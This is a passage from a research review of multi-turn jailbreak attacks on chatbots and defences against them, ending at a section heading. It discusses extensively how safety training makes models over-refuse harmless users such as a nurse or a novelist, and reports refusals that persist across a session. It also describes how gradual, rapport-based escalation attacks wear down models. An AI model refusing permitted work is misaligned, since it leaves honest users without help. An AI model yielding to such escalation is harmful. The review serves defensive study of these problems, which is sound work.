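If a model fails on turn 40, the previous 39 turns may have softened it up, or the user may simply have found the right message on the fortieth try. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, looked into this for attacks of up to five turns. They took successful attacks, dropped the earliest user messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote fresh replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of recent messages that gets the attack as far as it got originally:

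$$H = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_k \ge v - \epsilon\}$$

Here $v$ is the original attack's score, $\tilde{v}_k$ is the score when only the last $k$ messages remain, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. On average, about half of the messages were enough. For 111 successful five-turn attacks, the ratio was 0.51.

This probably understates how much history matters. Replies vary from one sample to the next, so when several lengths are tried and the shortest that works is kept, that length may have worked by chance. Wei and colleagues say that repeated replays would give more reliable estimates. Half of a five-turn attack is also two or three turns, so the final message usually needed some earlier context to work.

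Even so, the early messages seem to have mattered largely because they helped the attacker find the later ones. That fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's distance from its assistant role depends mostly on the latest message. It fits less well with Salmani and Lewis's observation that replies got worse while the user's messages got milder. Both findings might hold if only recent concessions matter, but nobody seems to have run the replay test on 50-turn conversations.

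Wei and colleagues also asked how far back a reward needs to reach when training a defence. They used TurnGate, a separate model that reads a conversation and decides on each turn whether to let it continue or block it. Normally its training credits a decision with the rewards from all later turns. They limited this to the next $K$ turns:

$$A_i^{(K)} = \sum_{j=i}^{\min(i+K,\,T)} r_j$$

Setting $K = 0$ trains each decision only on the reward from its own turn. Longer windows did better at TurnGate's usual blocking threshold. When each version used its own best threshold, the differences almost disappeared, and $K = 0$ did nearly as well as the full conversation. The rewards from longer windows had mostly shifted the model's scores up or down, and adjusting the threshold had the same effect.

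This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on long conversations with little compute, but it doesn't test future reward for a chatbot. TurnGate learned from recorded conversations, so its decisions couldn't change what the user and the chatbot wrote next. When a chatbot rounds up the dates, it changes what the manager can say next.

### Training for depth

The obvious remedy is longer simulated conversations, but they take much more computation because the model rereads the whole history before each reply. If every turn adds 200 tokens, the model reads 3,000 tokens in total over five turns and 255,000 over 50, which is 85 times as many. Saving intermediate results reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it. *SPINE* limited each of its tests to 100 items because of the computation required. Longer conversations also need a user who stays inventive. The attacker in *MTSA* isn't inventive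 enough, but the user in *SPINE*, which has a broad menu of tactics and may not repeat an argument, was still winning conversations after turn 20. Its most damaging tactics were emotional. They weakened the model's position on 44.3 percent of the turns that used them, compared with 20.0 percent for appeals to logic. The user chose when to use each tactic, so timing may explain part of that gap, but training data with hardly any warmth or distress omits the kind of pressure that worked best in *SPINE*.

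Inserting an attack late in a harmless history takes fewer resources. A developer could take a real 40-turn conversation about formatting documents and have the manager bring up the reference letter on turn 41. This trains the model to notice a harmful request after many ordinary ones. The developer can also vary the length of the harmless part while keeping the attack the same, which would finally separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure. However, the model gets no practice resisting forty turns of pressure. It may also learn to refuse whenever the subject changes abruptly, so some of the histories should switch just as abruptly to a harmless request.

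Yan and colleagues apply preference training to risky replies in the middle of a conversation. This spreads the training over more positions, but only within conversations of the length their attacker produces.

The third option is a curriculum, which starts with short conversations and lengthens them as the model improves. If a model gets through a 50-turn conversation without giving in 1 percent of the time, all eight attempts in a GRPO group will fail in 92 percent of cases, and the model will learn nothing from those groups. With five-turn conversations, the same model would produce a useful mixture of successes and failures. Once it resists reliably at five turns, the developer can move to ten and then twenty. The developer can also save a conversation at turn 30 and sample many continuations from there, so the model practices later turns without regenerating the first 30 each time.

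*SaFeR-Steer* does part of this by fine-tuning the model on finished conversations before exposing it to an adaptive attacker, but its stages differ in difficulty, not length. None of the studies described here has compared models trained on short conversations with models trained on long ones, or tested late insertion or a curriculum of increasing length against sustained persuasion. A developer who tries either method should report the hazard at each turn as well as the final success rate, since a model that fails 30 percent of the time by turn 5 needs different training from one that reaches that rate by turn 50.

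## Does the training make models suspicious of harmless long conversations?

Gradual attacks usually run for several turns and move from one subject to another, and some are friendly. Honest conversations often share these features, so a model trained on such attacks may become over-suspicious, meaning that it treats harmless long conversations as manipulation. Multi-turn safety training often makes models refuse more harmless requests. There is much less evidence about its effect on harmless long conversations, because most tests of over-refusal send the model one message at a time.

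### How a model could learn the wrong cue

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 attacks of five turns each and 1,000 harmless examples, of which 900 are single questions and 100 have five turns. A model that complies for four turns and refuses on the fifth would respond correctly to 1,900 of the 2,000 final requests. Only the 100 long harmless examples would teach it a better rule. Once deployed, this model would refuse every user who sent a fifth message.

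Warmth can mislead a model in the same way. If 80 percent of the attacks in the training data begin with small talk and only 10 percent of the harmless conversations do, small talk multiplies the odds of an attack by eight. A model that fits the data well will treat small talk as a sign of an attack, even if it is about equally common in attacks and harmless conversations among the model's actual users.

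Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied why refusals spread from harmful requests to harmless ones that merely sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. When a model learns to refuse a prompt $x$, its probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a measure of similarity between them:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \;\propto\; K(x', x)$$

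$K$ compares the gradients of the model's outputs on the two prompts, and is large when adjusting the same parameters affects both outputs. Throughout ordinary safety fine-tuning, $K$ stayed high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, so learning to refuse the harmful prompts also taught the model to refuse the harmless ones. The fine-tuning used 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Afterwards, two of the three models handled more than 90 percent of harmful prompts safely, but the rejection rate for harmful-sounding prompts had passed 20 percent. Partway through training, the smallest model had about a 10 percent chance of giving a stock refusal even to an ordinary question about hurricanes.

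These measurements cover single prompts. The same reasoning would apply to long conversations if harmless ones and attacks depended on mostly the same parameters, which seems likely when they share a subject and tone.

### A novelist, a nurse and a lonely user

Suppose a novelist spends thirty turns on a thriller about an arsonist and then asks for the chapter in which the character burns down a warehouse. The request is darker than anything before it, as the last request in a gradual attack would be. The model should write the chapter, including the fear, smoke and aftermath, but leave out working details that readers wouldn't miss. If the novelist then insists on exact materials and quantities, the model has reason to hesitate regardless of the previous thirty turns.

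A nurse asks about night shifts, then about a confused elderly patient, then about how much of a common painkiller would be dangerous for someone so frail. A good reply gives the usual dose limit, explains what lowers it in frail patients, lists the warning signs, and suggests checking the chart or calling the pharmacist. The model can't verify that the user is a nurse, but it hardly needs to because the same answer would suit anyone looking after the patient.

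The third user is lonely. After twenty messages about a bad year, he thanks the model for being the only one who listens, then asks for help writing to a brother he hasn't spoken to since their father's funeral. The model should kindly help him write the letter. His gratitude is no reason to refuse anything, though if he asked the model to promise that it would always be there, it should decline because it can't keep that promise.

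Current training data is probably more likely to make models wrongly suspicious of a nurse or a novelist than of a lonely user. The sample attack plans in X-Teaming give the user a professional reason for asking, so a model trained on such conversations could learn to distrust people who mention their jobs. Attacks built on affection are rarer, but if developers added more of them, models could learn to distrust lonely users too.

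The defence that Miah and colleagues built illustrates this risk. Its eleven cues of manipulation include claims of authority, hypothetical or fictional framing, emotional pressure and rapport-building, so the nurse, the novelist and the lonely user would each match at least one. The model also considers an innocent reading, so a cue alone isn't decisive. It flagged at least one cue on 85 percent of attack turns by turn 7 and on almost none in harmless conversations. But the harmless conversations used in training avoid sensitive topics, and if these did too, few of them would have resembled the nurse's.

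### When attacks are rare, most refusals are mistakes

Suppose one long conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a model catches 95 percent of attacks but wrongly refuses 5 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 long conversations, 100 are attacks, and the model refuses 95 of them. It also refuses 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Of its 5,090 refusals, about 2 percent are correct. In general, the share of refusals that are correct is

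$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are attacks, $c$ the share of attacks caught and $f$ the share of harmless conversations refused. For half of the refusals to be correct, $f$ would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

On a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations, 95 percent of the same model's refusals would be correct, so a developer might see nothing wrong with the model.

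Assuming one in 1,000 conversations is an attack, the model turns away about 53 honest users for every attack it stops, so only about 2 percent of its refusals stop an attack. That might be acceptable if the attacks sought help with a mass killing and the refusals covered only that subject, but it would be absurd for requests about reference letters.

Long conversations also give the model more chances to make this mistake. The defender in *ShallowDefend* decides on every turn whether to comply or refuse. If such a model wrongly refused 1 percent of harmless turns, and the errors were independent, about a third of harmless 40-turn conversations would contain at least one refusal.

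### What the training has cost on single messages

Most of the figures come from two tests. XSTest has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea with XSB, whose 340 safe prompts include translation exercises, role-play and questions about fictional characters. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that each model in *ShallowDefend* refused. "Instruction only" means the researchers told the untrained model to assess the request and write down a decision.

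| Training | Llama, XSTest | Llama, XSB | Qwen, XSTest | Qwen, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 30.0 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| SFT | 14.0 | 45.6 | 17.6 | 40.9 |
| DPO | 10.4 | 34.4 | 26.0 | 39.4 |
| Future reward | 10.8 | 36.5 | 38.4 | 53.5 |
| Yan and colleagues | 8.4 | 33.2 | 20.4 | 40.9 |
| X-Boundary | 16.8 | 50.3 | 18.8 | 49.1 |
| Instruction only, rule version | 8.0 | 33.8 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
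| Instruction only, judge version | 8.8 | 32.6 | 10.0 | 39.7 |
| Trained with the rule | 20.4 | 54.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
| Trained with the judge | 21.6 | 50.0 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

Training with either reward roughly doubled Llama's refusals on XSTest and increased Qwen's even more, which *ShallowDefend* describes as a real drawback. Each figure has a margin of error of about three to six points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance, but the increases over the original models are too large for that.

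On Qwen, much of the increase came before any training. In the rule version, the instruction alone raised refusals on XSB from 15.6 to 37.9 percent, more than half of the total rise. In the judge version, the instruction accounted for nearly all of the rise. Asking a model to think about what the user really wants seems to be enough to make some models suspicious. On Llama, the instruction added less than four points, and the rest of the increase came from training.

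The results for future reward are hard to reconcile. In the rerun above, it barely changed Llama's refusals on XSTest but raised Qwen's to 38.4 percent. In a table in the original paper, *MTSA*, the XSTest score, where lower is better, fell from 0.283 to 0.231 on Zephyr and from 0.340 to 0.252 on Llama-2. Both rival methods also lowered the score. The paper's text, however, reports a 5.62 percent increase in wrongful refusals. This conflicts with the table as printed, though the two may count partial refusals differently. The safest reading is that the method's effect on wrongful refusals varies with the model and that *MTSA* doesn't establish whether it raises or lowers them.

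Models trained on single prompts can also over-refuse heavily. Miah and colleagues also tested STAIR, a defence that trains a model to reason about safety on single prompts. The STAIR-trained model fully answered only 44.1 percent of the harmless requests in PHTest and 62.0 percent of those in XSTest, compared with 93.2 and 92.8 percent for the ordinary Llama model.

### Tests that contain a conversation

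A model could pass XSTest and still refuse every user on the twentieth turn. To measure over-suspicion, a tester has to compare a request made after a harmless conversation with the same request made alone:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless history},\, x) - P(\text{refuse} \mid x)$$

If a trained model refuses the nurse's question 20 percent of the time when the question is asked alone and 35 percent of the time after ten turns about hospital work, the history accounts for the 15 percentage point increase. The tester should then run the same comparison on the model without this training, since it may show some of the same increase.

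Such a test would also have to be large. A model that refuses none of 300 harmless conversations could still have a true refusal rate of 1 percent. At that rate, about nine in ten refusals in the base-rate example would be mistaken.

Yuan and colleagues come closer to answering this question with the multi-turn part of their benchmark, MS-XSB. It has 30 scenarios, such as a student debating controversial questions for an ethics course, with 20 prompts in each. Every prompt is safe within its scenario, though many would be unsafe outside it. People labelled the replies, rather than a judge model. DeepSeek-R1 complied with more than 60 percent of the prompts on average, while Qwen2-VL refused about 70 percent. Neither model had special training against multi-turn attacks.

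The high refusal rates are weaker evidence of over-suspicion than they look, because the model sees the scenario only on the first turn. After that, it gets the newest prompt and up to four of its own recent replies. At turn 20, it has to infer from replies 16 to 19 that it is talking to an ethics student, and if those replies were refusals, they may not mention the course at all. So some of the refusals may be reasonable given what the model could see. The published rates also average over all turns so far, which would make any change late in the conversation harder to detect.

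Other tests mix harmless requests with harmful ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model, scores every turn of its test conversations and counts refusing a harmless turn as a failure. However, every multi-turn conversation in the set includes at least one harmful turn, and the average length is three turns. The test can show whether a model stays helpful toward someone who has also asked for something harmful, but none of its conversations resembles the lonely user's.

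*ShallowDefend* assesses harmless dialogue only by the quality of replies on MT-Bench, scored from 1 to 10. Llama's score fell from 6.20 to 5.86 with the rule and to 5.21 with the judge. Qwen's rose from 6.08 to 7.36 with the rule and to 6.96 with the judge, almost entirely because of the instruction. Replies in ordinary dialogue therefore don't always get worse, but the 160 scored turns weren't chosen to look like attacks.

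### Users who explain themselves

A mistaken refusal does less damage if the user can correct it. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, measured this with 398 requests that look harmful but have a legitimate purpose. In one, the user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media and later explains that it's for a marketing course. The researchers simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. They give the length as 4 to 12 turns, but the totals average four replies per conversation, so the conversations evidently last two to six turns as this report counts them.

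Each request had a checklist of about 18 pieces of harmless information that would serve the user's real purpose. A judge checked which of these the model had supplied by the end of the conversation. Some simulated users made their purpose clear by explaining it or rewording the request. Others only complained, rephrased the request without making their purpose clear, or said things like "I see". The table shows the percentage of the checklist that five of the models supplied. It also shows harm, where each conversation gets the score of its worst reply, from 1 to 5, and the scores are averaged over conversations.

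| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the start | Purpose explained later | Never explained | Harm, explained later | Harm, never explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 52.5 | 15.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 28.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 42.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 44.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
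| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 75.2 | 49.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Thirteen of the 14 models supplied more of the checklist when the user explained the purpose later than when the user stated it at the start. That comparison is a little unfair, because a conversation with several replies has more chances to cover the list. Conversations in which the user never explained were equally long, so they are a better control. Compared with those, a later explanation added 21 to 26 points for four of the models in the table and 37 for GPT-OSS-120B. These models could evidently revise a first judgement when the user gave them a reason.

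The explanation also made the worst reply more harmful, and two of the models in the table scored close to 4, the judge's threshold for a harmful reply. Zheng and colleagues call this unsafe recovery. They also found that models which started out more cautious were no safer by the end.

An attacker can also say "it's for a marketing course". The researchers know that their users are honest because they took each purpose from human-checked annotations, but the model has only the user's word. The best result is therefore a high recovery score with a low harm score, which suggests that the model gave the student what they needed and would have given an impostor little more. None of the 14 models is one of the defenders from the multi-turn training experiments, so nobody yet knows whether training a model to resist pressure such as "but you already agreed" also makes it ignore honest explanations.

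Repeating a refused prompt is less effective. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) took harmless prompts that six models had refused and sent each one four more times. Between 1.9 and 15.0 percent of the prompts got at least one answer, depending on the model. These figures are rough because the two judges disagreed most about borderline replies, and under the most lenient counting rule every model's share was above 20 percent. Still, the models kept refusing most of the prompts, so a user refused by mistake would usually need to do more than repeat the question.

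### Rude users, and refusals that persist

A user's abuse can also lead a model to stop helping with a harmless task. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 48 conversations each. In each conversation, a user asks for help with something harmless, such as fixing code or planning, and becomes more abusive over five turns. By the fifth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended the exchange with no offer of further help in 50.0 percent of its conversations, and GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 31.2 percent. Four models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, never did.

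Counting only these endings would make Claude Fable 5 look completely helpful, because it said it was still available in all 48 final replies. But it did some work on the task in only seven of them, while GPT-5.5 did some in 38. A test of over-suspicion also needs to distinguish offering help from doing the work, because a wary model might stay polite to the novelist for another ten turns without ever writing the chapter.

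Withdrawing from an abusive user isn't over-suspicion, and many people would think it reasonable. A smaller comparison is more relevant, because the user was frustrated for five turns but never insulting. Only one of those 64 conversations ended in a flat withdrawal, compared with 11 of 96 abusive ones on the same tasks. However, Guey and colleagues warn that the two sets of messages differed in several respects besides the insults.

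There is less evidence about refusals that last. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes a single session of 86 turns. The model readily analysed all sorts of companies and institutions, but whenever the subject was its own provider or that provider's policies, it said the function was unavailable or that it lacked the internal documents. Lee calls this learned incapacity, by analogy with learned helplessness in psychology, and writes the tendency to refuse as

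$$P_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(A - C)}}$$

where $A$ is the pressure from safety rules and company policy, $C$ is the model's ability to do the task and $\beta$ sets how sharply refusal responds to the gap. Lee offers these quantities as a way of describing the transcript and doesn't claim that they exist inside the model.

In this session, the model kept refusing on one subject for a long time but answered normally on everything else, so the session suggests little about the effect of conversation length. It also can't show that one refusal led to the next. To test that, a researcher would have to replace the first refusal with a helpful answer, then continue the conversation many times from both versions. If the model refused more often in the version with the original refusal, an early mistake with the nurse could lead to more refusals later in her conversation.

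A model can handle an emotional conversation badly without refusing anything. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose emotions rose in stages. They found that mainstream chatbots stayed polite but became repetitive, moralised rigidly or let their boundaries blur, and that these failures became more likely as the emotion intensified. Many of the simulated users were justifying bad behaviour, so some firmness was appropriate. But the lonely user has done nothing wrong, and a lecture about healthy attachments would serve him almost as badly as a refusal.

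### Harmless conversations with the shape of an attack

The most direct remedy is to make the harmless examples resemble the attacks in everything except the harm. *ShallowDefend* matched its harmless dialogues to its attacks in form and depth, but over-refusal on XSTest and XSB still rose sharply, likely because the dialogues and attacks differed in subject. The attacks came from a list of harmful requests and the harmless dialogues from ordinary chats, so dangerous-sounding words still predicted the label, and XSTest and XSB test how models respond to those words. The matching may have prevented suspicion of long conversations, but single-message tests couldn't detect that.

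Miah and colleagues also matched harmless conversations to attacks in subject and escalation. They took 600 sensitive but harmless requests and had a model write up to three earlier turns that escalate toward each one. Like the nurse's conversation, the results escalate as an attack does but end in a legitimate request. During the reinforcement learning stage, they mixed these conversations into every batch with attacks and ordinary chats. That stage raised the share of harmless PHTest requests that the model fully answered from 85.8 to 93.0 percent, and halved the average success rate of seven attacks from 29.0 to 14.5 percent. So a model can become more resistant to attacks and less inclined to refuse harmless requests at the same time.

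This is the most encouraging result on over-refusal in the field, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the 600 conversations. The same stage introduced a reward that heavily penalises refusing a harmless request, which could have produced much of the gain. Another part of the reward slightly favours suspicion. The model rates each conversation's risk from 1 to 5 and receives 1 for the right score, −0.2 for a score one point too high and −0.4 for one point too low. If it can't decide between "sensitive but harmless" and the next score up, the higher score has the higher expected reward once its probability passes 46 percent. The over-refusal tests again used single prompts, so the evaluation lacked the conversations that would best show the benefit.

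### More harmless data

Attacks usually make up a far larger share of training data than of real conversations. A model trained on an even mix of attacks and harmless conversations behaves as though half of its long conversations were attacks. The 95 percent model in the base-rate example is 19 times as likely to refuse an attack as a harmless conversation, so when the two are equally common, 95 percent of the conversations it refuses are attacks. Among real users, where only 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack, that figure falls to about 2 percent.

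In *ShallowDefend*, training on a larger share of harmless conversations reduced over-refusal only slightly. This may be because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from an ordinary chat if every attempt already earns the full reward. A hundred harmless conversations that the model sometimes refuses could therefore reduce over-refusal more than a thousand ordinary chats.

A trainer might instead multiply the reward on harmless conversations by ten. This has no effect under GRPO, because the method divides each score by the spread within its group, so the factor of ten cancels out. The trainer would have to weight the updates rather than the rewards, which has much the same effect as changing the mixture of training conversations.

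### Redirecting instead of refusing

If the model is unsure whether a novelist's request is harmless, it can redirect, for example by offering to write the chapter from the investigator's point of view. Redirection is usually better than refusal, but the evidence that training for it reduces over-refusal is mixed. The judge-based version of *ShallowDefend* allows redirection, unlike the rule-based version. On Qwen, the judge-based version refused fewer harmless requests on both XSB and XSTest but was also less safe. On Llama, it did slightly better on XSB and slightly worse on XSTest. The two versions also use different rewards, so redirection may not be responsible for either result.

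*ALTSTEER* (2026) changes a model's activations so that it offers constructive alternatives instead of flat refusals. In its multi-turn test, putting one harmless question before each harmful request did little to hide the harm. The mechanism that recognises harmful requests still activated 89.5 percent of the time, down from 93.0. The test didn't cover whether the mechanism also activates in long harmless conversations.

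Redirecting a user can amount to refusing the request. The lonely user asked for help with a letter, so a reply that gives him a helpline number instead is a refusal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* sensibly counts steering a harmless request elsewhere as a failure. Human labellers in that project agreed with one another much more once refusing and redirecting were merged into one category, so the two are evidently hard to tell apart.

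### Contrastive training

Lu, Xu and colleagues try to stop refusals from spreading in the first place. Before safety training, they take 250 harmful-sounding prompts and 500 harmful ones and train the model to push the two groups apart in the activations of a middle layer, $h$. The later layers stay frozen. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that

$$\lVert K(x', x) \rVert \;\le\; c\, h_{x'}^{\top} Q\, h_x + \Delta$$

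where $Q$ weights the directions in which the two activations are compared, $c$ is a constant and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. Making the activations less alike lowers this ceiling on $K$, so later lessons about refusing harmful prompts should carry over less. When they measured $K$ after the contrastive stage, it had fallen substantially between the two groups.

On OR-Bench, a test whose prompts were not in the training data, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71 percent of harmful-sounding requests after the contrastive stage, compared with 34 percent after safety training alone. Llama-3-8B rose from 59 to 85 percent. The share of harmful prompts handled safely fell by only one or two points. Adding the same 250 prompts to the ordinary fine-tuning data worked less well, raising Qwen to 53 percent and leaving Llama at 59. The models also lost some knowledge in the contrastive stage, with Llama's score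 on one science test falling from 45 to 39 percent.

All of these tests use single prompts. The obvious extension to long conversations, which is untested, would train the model to separate each attack internally from a harmless conversation with the same tone and length. Results for X-Boundary, which also separates harmful from harmless text inside the model, give reason for caution. When *ShallowDefend* applied X-Boundary to two models using multi-turn data, both refused about half of the harmless prompts in XSB.

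### Asking before refusing

A clarifying question is the least burdensome option when the answer would change what the model should say. In the base-rate example, each of the 4,995 honest users would have to send one extra message instead of being refused. The *Beam Model Technical Report* accepts such questions as a proper response to a harmless request. Zheng and colleagues show that models make good use of explanations, but their users gave these without being asked. Training a model to ask for an explanation at the right moment in a long conversation remains untested, and a model that asked too often, such as by questioning the novelist every third turn, would be tiresome.

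The question must also be easy for an honest user to answer. "Why do you want to know?" asks for an explanation, which an attacker can make up. In the reference letter example, the model could ask whether the company gave the employee the award. An honest manager can say yes and get the letter, but so can a dishonest one, so the question doesn't better protect the future employer. It does require the dishonest manager to state the lie outright instead of letting the model gradually come to write it.

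## What have AI developers done about long conversations in their products?

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated users, and many used small open models. Companies that run chatbots also see real people in very long conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

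The person in that example isn't trying to manipulate anyone, but the model receives much the same input as it would from a patient attacker who builds rapport. In both cases, the conversation is long and emotional, and the model has already been supportive many times. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted furthest from the assistant role in conversations of this kind. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the problem occurs in a real product, but OpenAI gave no failure rate or number of messages, so we can't tell how often it occurs.

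### The October 2025 update to GPT-5

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with August's on two new tests. The emotional reliance test checks for replies that break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The mental health test does the same for conversations where the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A language model grades the replies, and the score is the share it marks acceptable.

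That share rose from 50.7 to 97.6 percent for emotional reliance and from 27.3 to 92.6 percent for mental health. OpenAI created these tests for the October launch, so it could check the new model before release but could test the August model only after it had launched. An asterisk marks both August figures for this reason.

OpenAI also warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, since it built the tests around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well. Choosing cases this way makes a newer model look better than it is. Suppose two models each mishandle 5 kinds of conversation out of 100, but not the same 5. On a test built from the older model's failures, the older model would score near zero and the newer one near 100 percent, although neither is safer overall. The October model probably is better, since the addendum also reports that unsatisfactory replies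 fell by 65 to 80 percent overall. But failures fell by 95 and 90 percent on the two tests, so the tests seem to exaggerate the improvement.

### Conversations that have already gone wrong

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes these tests as typically very long conversations, with earlier turns seeded with undesired behaviour from past models. In the reference letter example, a tester would take a conversation in which an older model had already rounded up the dates and added the award, and ask the new model to answer the manager's next message. The new model would have to recover from concessions it didn't make. OpenAI uses these conversations to evaluate models, and doesn't say whether it also trains on them.

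A seeded history is harder than a clean one because a good answer has to contradict what the assistant seems to have been saying, perhaps for dozens of turns. A clean history also lets a model avoid the hard part altogether. Let $p$ be the chance that a conversation goes wrong early, $f_b$ the chance of a bad final reply after that has happened, and $f_c$ the chance of one when it hasn't. A test that starts from the first message then measures

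$$P(\text{bad final reply}) = p\,f_b + (1-p)\,f_c$$

If $p$ is 5 percent, $f_b$ is 60 percent and $f_c$ is 1 percent, the result is about 4 percent, and the model looks fairly safe. A seeded test measures $f_b$ directly and gives 60 percent. It also needs far fewer conversations, since only about 25 in 500 ordinary ones would go wrong early enough to test recovery.

The seeded score doesn't depend on $p$, so it can't show how often a model would need to recover. It also doesn't separate the effect of the bad replies from that of length or subject. That would require running the same conversations with the bad replies rewritten as good ones, and the GPT-5.1 card reports no such comparison.

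OpenAI rescored both versions of GPT-5 for that card, alongside GPT-5.1 Instant. The figures are percentages of acceptable replies:

| Test | August GPT-5, as first reported | October GPT-5, as first reported | August GPT-5, rescored | October GPT-5, rescored | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7 | 97.6 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Mental health | 27.3 | 92.6 | 25.1 | 94.4 | 88.3 |
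| Self-harm, user intent | 87.4 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 | 85.8 | 94.3 | 95.0 |

The August model's score for emotional reliance rose by 18 points between the two documents, although it was nominally the same model. OpenAI had said in October that the new tests might change, and presumably either they or the grading did. The large gains remain after the rescoring, but the gain on self-harm intent fell from six points in October to zero in November. That category is the closest to OpenAI's hotline example, so the October update is weak evidence that the company had fixed that failure.

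The share of bad replies then rose with GPT-5.1 Instant, from 5.6 to 11.7 percent on the mental health test and from 1.4 to 5.5 percent on the emotional reliance test. OpenAI calls the decline slight, but the share roughly doubled on the first test and roughly quadrupled on the second. The same model improved from 85.0 to 97.6 percent on a test that inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests, so jailbreak results alone would not have revealed the decline.

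OpenAI also measured how often real users received bad replies during small trials before launch. These live results sometimes showed the opposite change from the seeded tests. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons at more length, did slightly worse than its predecessor on the seeded test of emotional reliance (78.5 percent, down from 81.2) but better with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live improvement. Both results can be true because a model can go wrong early less often, which lowers $p$, and still be slightly worse at recovering once it has, which raises $f_b$. Most of the other live results were too uncertain to draw much from.

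### Risk that becomes clear only gradually

A nurse who asks how much of a painkiller would endanger a frail patient should get an answer, but the same question means something different from a user who wrote forty messages earlier that they wanted to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes how the company tried to make the model use this kind of context. With advice from mental health experts, it changed its policies and training so that ChatGPT would notice warning signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others that build up over a conversation, and take them into account when answering later requests.

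OpenAI reports that in tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell what share of the failures was removed. A 50 percent gain could be a rise from 40 to 60 percent, which removes a third of the failures, or from 60 to 90 percent, which removes three-quarters of them.

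The figures limit how good the old model could have been. If the 50 percent gain is relative, the old model gave the intended response in at most 67 percent of the suicide and self-harm cases, because the new rate can't exceed 100 percent. If the gain is in percentage points, the old rate was at most 50 percent. Either way, the old model failed in at least a third of these cases. OpenAI designed them to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use was presumably much lower. For harm to others, the old model could have given the intended response in as many as 86 percent of cases, so the smaller gain may only mean that there was less to fix.

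The same update introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can read them when the user starts a new conversation. They do not change how the chatbot itself was trained. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Without them, a user could express an intention to hurt someone in one chat and ask a related question in another, where the model would not detect the risk.

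On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52 percent for harm to others and 39 percent for suicide and self-harm. Training and summaries both contributed to these gains, because OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the summaries, and it published no result for either alone. The gains within a single conversation are easier to credit to training, because the model already has the whole conversation in its context and a summary of earlier chats should add little. This is an inference, however, since OpenAI attributes the results to the updates together.

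To check whether the summaries made the model overly suspicious in everyday chats, OpenAI compared replies written with and without them and found that users had no meaningful preference. Few everyday chats resemble a crisis, though, so this result is weak evidence of how the model treats a novelist writing about a suicidal character or a nurse on a difficult ward. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make the model wary of a harmless user in later conversations as well, and the user might not know why.

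Other safeguards do not change the model's parameters. In August 2025, OpenAI listed classifiers to block replies that break its rules, reminders to take a break during very long sessions, and human review of conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others. A blocking classifier makes the product safer because it can stop a bad reply however the user obtained it, but the model remains just as easy to persuade. Some content still got through, OpenAI said, because the classifier underestimated how serious it was.

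### Anthropic's simulated users

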